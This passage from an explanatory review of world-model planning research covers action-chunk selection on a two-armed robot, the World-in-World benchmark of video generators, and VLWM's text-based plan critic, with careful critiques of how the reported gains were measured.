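For each decision, the original model proposed eight action chunks. Given each chunk, the retrained model predicted the future state three times and estimated the value of each prediction five times, which gave 15 values. The program checked whether most of these values indicated success or failure, and averaged only the values in that majority. The robot then executed the chunk with the highest average. The retrained model is a world model in the narrow sense because it takes the candidate action as input.

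The developers tested this on a real two-armed robot that had to put candies in a bowl and a candy in a ziploc bag, both from difficult starting positions. The average score, which gives partial credit, rose by 12.5 points. They also trained a version that scored each action directly from the current state, without predicting a future. Ranking predicted futures did better, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning to score actions directly from so few recordings.

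The gain may be somewhat inflated. Of the 648 recordings, 505 came from earlier tests in which five policies each had 101 attempts from the same set of starting positions. If the selection test reused some of those positions, the judge's data already included outcomes from them. The selection test also covered only two tasks.

Selection was also slow. Each decision took 4.9 seconds on eight high-end graphics processors, while the policy alone took 0.95 seconds on one. Each chunk covers only two seconds of movement.

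This result doesn't contradict the RoboCasa experiments, because Yuan and colleagues used the released model without the extra training. That model had learned to estimate values mostly from successful demonstrations, and its estimates for candidates at the same decision typically differed by only about 0.002. Training the judge on failures probably explains part of the difference between the two results, but the tasks, the number of candidates and the averaging method also differed. Testing this directly would require rerunning the RoboCasa comparison with a retrained judge.

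### Scoring world models by the tasks they help complete

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much video generators help an agent complete tasks, whereas developers often judge them by how realistic their videos look. At each step, the agent proposes two to five plans, the generator predicts what each would look like, and a VLM picks one. The agent carries out some or all of that plan, then repeats the process from its new view. It compares plans at every decision, unlike the agents that had to choose when to consult a simulator.

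In active recognition, the agent moves around to identify a partly hidden object. In image-goal navigation, it must reach the place shown in a photograph. In the third task, it explores a home and then answers questions about it, and in the fourth, it manipulates objects with a simulated arm. The last two columns compare the agent alone with the agent using the best generator tested.

| Task | Source of the plans | Episodes | Alone | With best generator |
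|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active recognition (% success) | VLM | 551 | 50.3 | 64.8 |
| Image-goal navigation (% success) | VLM | 144 | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Image-goal navigation (% success) | simple movement rules | 144 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| Answering questions (score out of 100) | VLM | 184 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Manipulation (% success) | VLM | 200 | 44.5 | 46.5 |
| Manipulation (% success) | 3D diffusion policy | 200 | 24.0 | 44.7 |

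Image-goal navigation is the clearest case, because the agent uses predictions only to choose its route. With each of the 16 generators tested, the VLM succeeded in more episodes than it did alone, by 1 to 16 out of 144. The table shows the best of the 16, so it overstates the typical gain. The comparison also combines two changes, because the agent with a generator both considers several plans and sees predictions of where they lead.

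Choosing among poor plans improves results only so far. Simple movement rules succeeded about ten times as often with a generator as without one, but still less often than a VLM that planned its route without a generator.

Active recognition also improves because the VLM uses the predicted views to help identify the object. In manipulation, the VLM's two-point gain amounts to four episodes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between a gripper and objects is much harder to simulate than a change of viewpoint.

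The large gain for the diffusion policy is misleading. Zhang and colleagues removed the policy's text input to make its proposals more varied, so it had no information about which version of the task to perform. The VLM that chose among the proposals did receive the goal. Selection can supply information that a policy lacks, but 24.0% is not a fair baseline for a policy that receives instructions.

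Generators that made better-looking videos did not reliably lead to more success. Success in active recognition was more closely related to what Zhang and colleagues call controllability, which measures how well the predicted views match what the agent sees after the same actions. Some generators drifted or invented scenery when the only command was to go forward, so an agent that judges plans by such videos may choose one for the wrong reason.

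Training a generator further on clips paired with recorded actions usually helped. It raised success in image-goal navigation from 38.2% to 45.1% for the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1. A much smaller generator, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 43.1% after the same kind of training, matching the best generator that had no extra training. But a five-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 gained nothing in navigation, and the best result in active recognition came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had no extra training.

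In active recognition with the small generator, raising the average number of simulations per episode from 3 to 11 also increased the success rate from 53.4% to 61.0%.

*WorldArena* (2026) extends this kind of testing to other uses, scoring world models on image quality and on how well they supply training data, predict a policy's success rate and plan actions that a simulated robot carries out. *World Model for Robot Learning* explains that results on such tests can differ from visual scores because, when an agent acts repeatedly on generated futures, small errors accumulate until control breaks down.

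### Predicting outcomes in sentences

In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) predicted outcomes in text instead of generating video. Their model, VLWM, has eight billion parameters and plans everyday activities for people, such as cooking or home repairs.

VLWM's training data came from about 180,000 instructional and first-person videos, captioned at several time scales. A language model turned the captions into a goal, a description of the desired final state, and a list of actions, each followed by the change it causes. For cooking tomato and eggs, one action is to preheat the skillet, and the change listed after it is that the skillet goes from cold to hot and is ready for the eggs. VLWM learned to generate this kind of text when given the start of a video.

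VLWM can write a single plan from beginning to end. It can also write several, each with its predicted changes, and let a second model called the critic choose. The critic is a language model that gives each plan a cost, which should be low when the plan makes progress towards the goal. It learned from comparisons that Chen and colleagues could generate without human labels. A plan should cost less after a valid next step than before it, and more after a step from an unrelated task. Shuffling the steps should also raise the cost. For each pair, training minimises

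L = max(0, 1 + C_better − C_worse)² + 0.01 (C_better² + C_worse²)

where C_better and C_worse are the costs of the two plans. (The published formula has a minus sign before the first term, which must be a misprint because it would reward wrong rankings.) If the better plan costs −2 and the worse one −1.5, the first term is (1 − 2 + 1.5)² = 0.25, so training keeps pushing the costs apart until they differ by at least 1. The second term stops them from growing without limit.

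To test the full system, Chen and colleagues had annotators watch the start of a video and choose between two plans from anonymous models, in 550 comparisons. They converted the choices to Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. VLWM scored 1261 when the critic chose among 20 plans, while Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model, scored 1099. Chen and colleagues report a 27% improvement over VLWM's single-plan mode, which they list at 992.

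However, the description of the experiment shows that the 992 belongs to the plans the critic rated worst, not to VLWM's ordinary first plan, so the 27% compares the critic's highest-rated plans with its lowest-rated ones. A percentage difference in Elo also means little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The 269-point gap corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons, which shows that people usually prefer the plans the critic rated best to those it rated worst. How much selection improves on a typical plan remains unknown.

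The plans the critic rejected had obvious faults. One for making fish curry included the step "Add significance", and another for beef tacos began with a garbled instruction to add ingredients to a slow cooker. The plans it scored best could also be flawed. It gave a very low cost to a plan for using a tapping gun that inserted a new gun head before removing the old one and ended by filling the gun with "disposable scoops". On a harder test, picking the correctly ordered plan out of four, a version of the critic was right 45.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

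Predicting the change after each action seems to help the critic judge plans. In one test, Chen and colleagues appended unrelated steps to a correct plan and checked whether the critic gave the lowest cost at the point where the goal was reached. It did so 96.9% of the time with the predicted changes and 88.1% with the actions alone. On first-person kitchen videos, the rates were 90.1% and 64.0%. Part of the gap may come from unfamiliar input, because the critic had trained mostly on text that included those changes. The unrelated steps also resembled the ones it had learned to reject.
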